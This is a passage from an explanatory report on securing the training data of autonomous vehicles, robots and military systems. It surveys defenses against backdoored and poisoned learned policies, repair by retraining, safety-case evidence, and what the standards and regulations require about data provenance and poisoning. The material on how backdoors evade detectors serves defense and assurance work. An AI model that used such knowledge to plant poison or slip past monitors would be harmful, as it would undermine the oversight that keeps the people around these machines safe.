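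The TMT paper did not test its defense against an attacker who knew about it. Of the four defenses that work during operation, only TrustVLA has had such a test. The test used backdoors trained, at two strengths, to imitate the internal patterns of clean runs, and the detector caught all 50 triggered runs at each strength. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one type of attack and one way of evading the detector.

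A developer also has to decide what the machine does when an alarm sounds. A robot arm can usually stop, but at TMT's highest false-alarm rate, an arm doing 1,000 runs a day would stop about 86 times a day because of false alarms. A van on a motorway can't simply brake, so it might hand control to a simpler backup system and pull over. An attacker could exploit either response by showing the machine something suspicious to make it stop.

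Whatever the response, the machine should save the sensor data and instructions from around each alarm. They may be the only available record of the trigger, which the TMT team's repair method requires. That method retrains a copy of the poisoned policy on matching scenes with and without the trigger, so that it responds to both as the original did without it. In simulation, success on triggered tasks rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, and success on tasks without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The repair targets only the trigger shown in retraining, so a second backdoor could survive it.

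## Show assessors that the data are fit for use

A developer who has cleaned, extended and tested the data still has to convince assessors who took no part in the work, such as a vehicle approval authority, an insurer or a military review board. Developers usually do this with a safety case, a document that sets out a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two.

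The argument linking the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to leave out. Suppose the maker of the delivery van claims that its pedestrian detector has trained on enough rainy nights, and cites the 640 pedestrian crossings in its coverage table as evidence. The count alone doesn't show that 640 is enough. The developer could train the detector on 160, 320 and all 640 crossings, and test each version on pedestrians from streets not in the training data. If the three versions miss 12%, 8% and 7.5% of them (invented figures), more crossings of the same kind would barely help, but if they miss 12%, 8% and 5%, the archive is still too small.

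### A short case for a pedestrian detector

BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025), from the British standards body, works through a similar example for a learned object detector. A much shorter case for the van might claim that the detector's training data cover its operational design domain and that nobody has tampered with them. That claim has five parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Weak point |
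|---|---|---|
| The list of conditions is complete | Written operational design domain, review of driver interventions | Some conditions have never come up |
| Each condition has enough pedestrians | Coverage table, tests with more and less data | "Pedestrian" may hide rare groups, such as wheelchair users |
| The labels are right | Two people recheck 600 random events and find no errors | The sample can miss a small number of bad labels |
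| Nobody changed the files after recording | Signed manifests, recomputed hashes | Someone may have stolen a signing key |
| Nobody planted poison before the files were signed | Screening results, a drill with planted clips, contributor counts | The checks find only some kinds of poison |

The label check is much better evidence against accidental errors than against poisoning. It found no errors in 600 events, so the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.5% of the labels are wrong. The van's archive has 54,740 pedestrian events, so about 270 could still be mislabeled. A detector can probably tolerate 270 accidental errors scattered at random, but 270 planted events could be more than enough to create a backdoor. If an attacker had planted 50, the sample would have a 42% chance of including at least one, and the checkers would still have to notice it.

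The last row is the weakest, and it leaves out the data behind any pretrained model that the van's maker started from. No available evidence can establish that nobody has tampered with the data. It would be more honest to claim that nobody has changed the files since the vans signed them, and that the screening caught 97 of 100 planted clips of three named kinds, because an assessor can check both statements.

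Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A carmaker with a hundred million uneventful miles could easily make the same assumption about its data, so the assessor should look for evidence that the data are unfit for use as well as evidence that they are fit.

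### What the standards ask about data

The closest match for the van is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, first published in December 2024. It covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce than a full international standard, and ISO must convert it to one or withdraw it within six years. ISO/PAS 8800 describes properties that a developer can use to build a safety argument. For datasets, these include completeness, representativeness, integrity and traceability. It gives no detailed advice on particular methods such as deep neural networks. Its scope lists inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors as causes of dangerous behaviour, but not deliberate tampering.

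ISO 21448, first published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, a detector that works as designed may still miss a pedestrian behind an umbrella. The standard classifies driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to discover the unknown hazards and reduce the risk from the known ones. Searching fleet logs for rare events serves the same purpose. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so a developer could follow it carefully without ever checking the data for poisoning.

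UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a standard from the American organisation UL, requires a complete safety case for a product that operates without a human driver. It lists topics the case must address, including the data used for machine learning. It sets no pass mark and leaves most security work to a separate plan.

In aviation, the main text is a concept paper from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, now in its second issue. It treats the origin of data and their protection from corruption as matters of data quality. In a 2026 summary for aviation authorities, EASA also lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on how well the data represent the conditions of use. However, the concept paper covers only AI that assists people or works in a team with them, so it does not cover a drone that flies and makes decisions without human supervision.

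EASA has begun turning this guidance into rules. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the first proposal to 10 November 2025, and that proposal does not appear to have been adopted yet. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems in road vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as number 185, covering vehicles including cars, buses, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers. A parallel text serves countries outside the UN's type-approval system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that text requires manufacturers to have a safety management system,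 test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, provide a safety case, and carry out monitoring after release.

Regulation 185's effective date is less clear. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, but UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption. The forum adopted its regulation on automated lane keeping in June 2020, for example, and it took effect in January 2021.

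According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Evidence about training data would therefore go into the manufacturer's own safety case. Published summaries of the rules don't mention training data or poisoning. The draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs describes covers the credibility of simulators used for testing but adds no obligations.

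### The EU AI Act and the machines it reaches

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, and any gaps that remain. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place where the system will work, so a detector trained only on data from California would need more data before it was used in Sweden. The Act also requires technical documentation that describes where the datasets came from and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned them.

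Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pretrained components. It addresses poisoning more directly than the other civil texts described here, but it doesn't specify how many poisoned examples a developer's checks should be able to find.

Neither article applies directly to a driverless car, so the delivery van's maker has no direct duty under Article 10. The act leaves cars, farm vehicles and aircraft, including drones within EU aviation law, to their own sector laws, but the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to this obligation.

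Factory robots are a harder case. The act's 2024 text covered machinery directly only if the AI was a safety component or the product itself, and the law also required an outside body to assess the product. A learned detector that stops a robot arm when someone comes near would probably be covered, but a policy that sorts screws probably wouldn't, even though a backdoor could make it drop them. Lawmakers reconsidered how the act treats machinery while negotiating the 2026 amendments, so a robot maker should check the amended annex before relying on the original.

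The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists separately, such as software that manages road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies hadn't finished the technical standards meant to detail these duties. Purely military systems are exempt from the act.

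### What the Pentagon requires

The main US rule for military systems is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers armed systems, so it doesn't apply to an unarmed surveillance drone. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, both before formal development and again before use. The department must test these weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt.

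The directive sets detailed requirements for testing but only vague ones for data. It requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit, AI that withstands adversarial attacks, and monitoring for changes in the data that a weapon receives in use. It also requires tests of whether engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new data. But it never mentions data poisoning, and it uses the word "training" only for training people. Its definition of failure includes enemy infiltration of the supply chain, which could cover a poisoned dataset from a contractor.

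The directive also does not specify whether new training data alone would trigger a new senior review. It requires that review if a weapon's algorithms change substantially, but retraining on different recordings can change the weapon's behaviour while the algorithm stays the same. The directive does require tests after any change to a system already in use.

Later orders could make the rules more specific. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and gave agencies 120 days to submit standard test methods and baseline AI security practices. Those practices could cover poisoning, because the memorandum's definition of AI security includes data pipelines and labelling systems. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need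 an Overhaul*, and no public report of its release seems to have appeared since.

A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 requires teams that use AI in software development to record the models and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers tools that generate or test code. Directive 3000.09 has no equivalent requirement for the images used to train a weapon to recognise a tank.

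In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten came from more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common these problems are.

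### The texts side by side

| Text | Status | Coverage | Provenance | Poisoning | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | AI in road vehicles | Traceable datasets | Not among the causes it lists | Safety argument |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Road-vehicle hazards without a fault | Not a main topic | Excluded as a security threat | Scenario analysis and tests |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Products without a human driver | Left to the developer's argument | Left to a security plan | Full safety case |
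| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Aviation AI that assists or teams with people | Origin of data | Part of the security assessment | Data controls, tests and safety assessment |
| UN Regulation 185 | Binding in countries that apply it, once in force | Automated driving | Not in published summaries | Not in published summaries | Safety case, management system, tests and monitoring |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk AI, but cars and aircraft only through sector law | Origin and preparation of data | Named | Technical documentation |
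| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the department | Armed systems | Auditable data sources | Not named | Tests, plus senior reviews for most autonomous weapons |

The voluntary texts can still matter, because a customer can write them into a contract and an assessor can use them to judge a safety case.

### Should the rules set a number?

None of these texts sets a measurable threshold for training data. The AI Act requires data that are "sufficiently representative", the goal of ISO/PAS 8800 is the absence of unreasonable risk, and the Pentagon's directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in its weapons. The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains none.

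Without a required minimum, developers can choose a threshold that their data already meet. One carmaker might decide that 600 night-time pedestrians are enough while another insists on 60,000, and an assessor would have little basis for rejecting the lower figure. A common minimum would also protect careful companies from competitors who save money by collecting less data.

However, nobody knows what the number should be, since a few poisoned examples can ruin one model and barely affect another. A limit of 0.1% poison would allow 100 poisoned clips in an archive of 100,000. To confirm that limit by random inspection, reviewers would have to watch about 3,000 clips and find no poison, and they would have to be certain to recognise any poison they saw. Developers would also collect data to meet the target, so if the minimum were 500 night-time events, they could collect 500 clips of the same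 crossing.

Thresholds for the checks are easier to justify than thresholds for the data. An assessor could require every file in the final training run to match a signed manifest, and the screening to catch at least 95 of 100 planted clips of each kind in an unannounced drill. The figure of 95 would be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could pass with another kind of poison still in the data. But an assessor could measure both results today, on a small robotics dataset or a large fleet archive. The developer could also write a target for the amount of data, and the reason for it, into the safety case before training begins, which would make the target harder to lower after a disappointing test.
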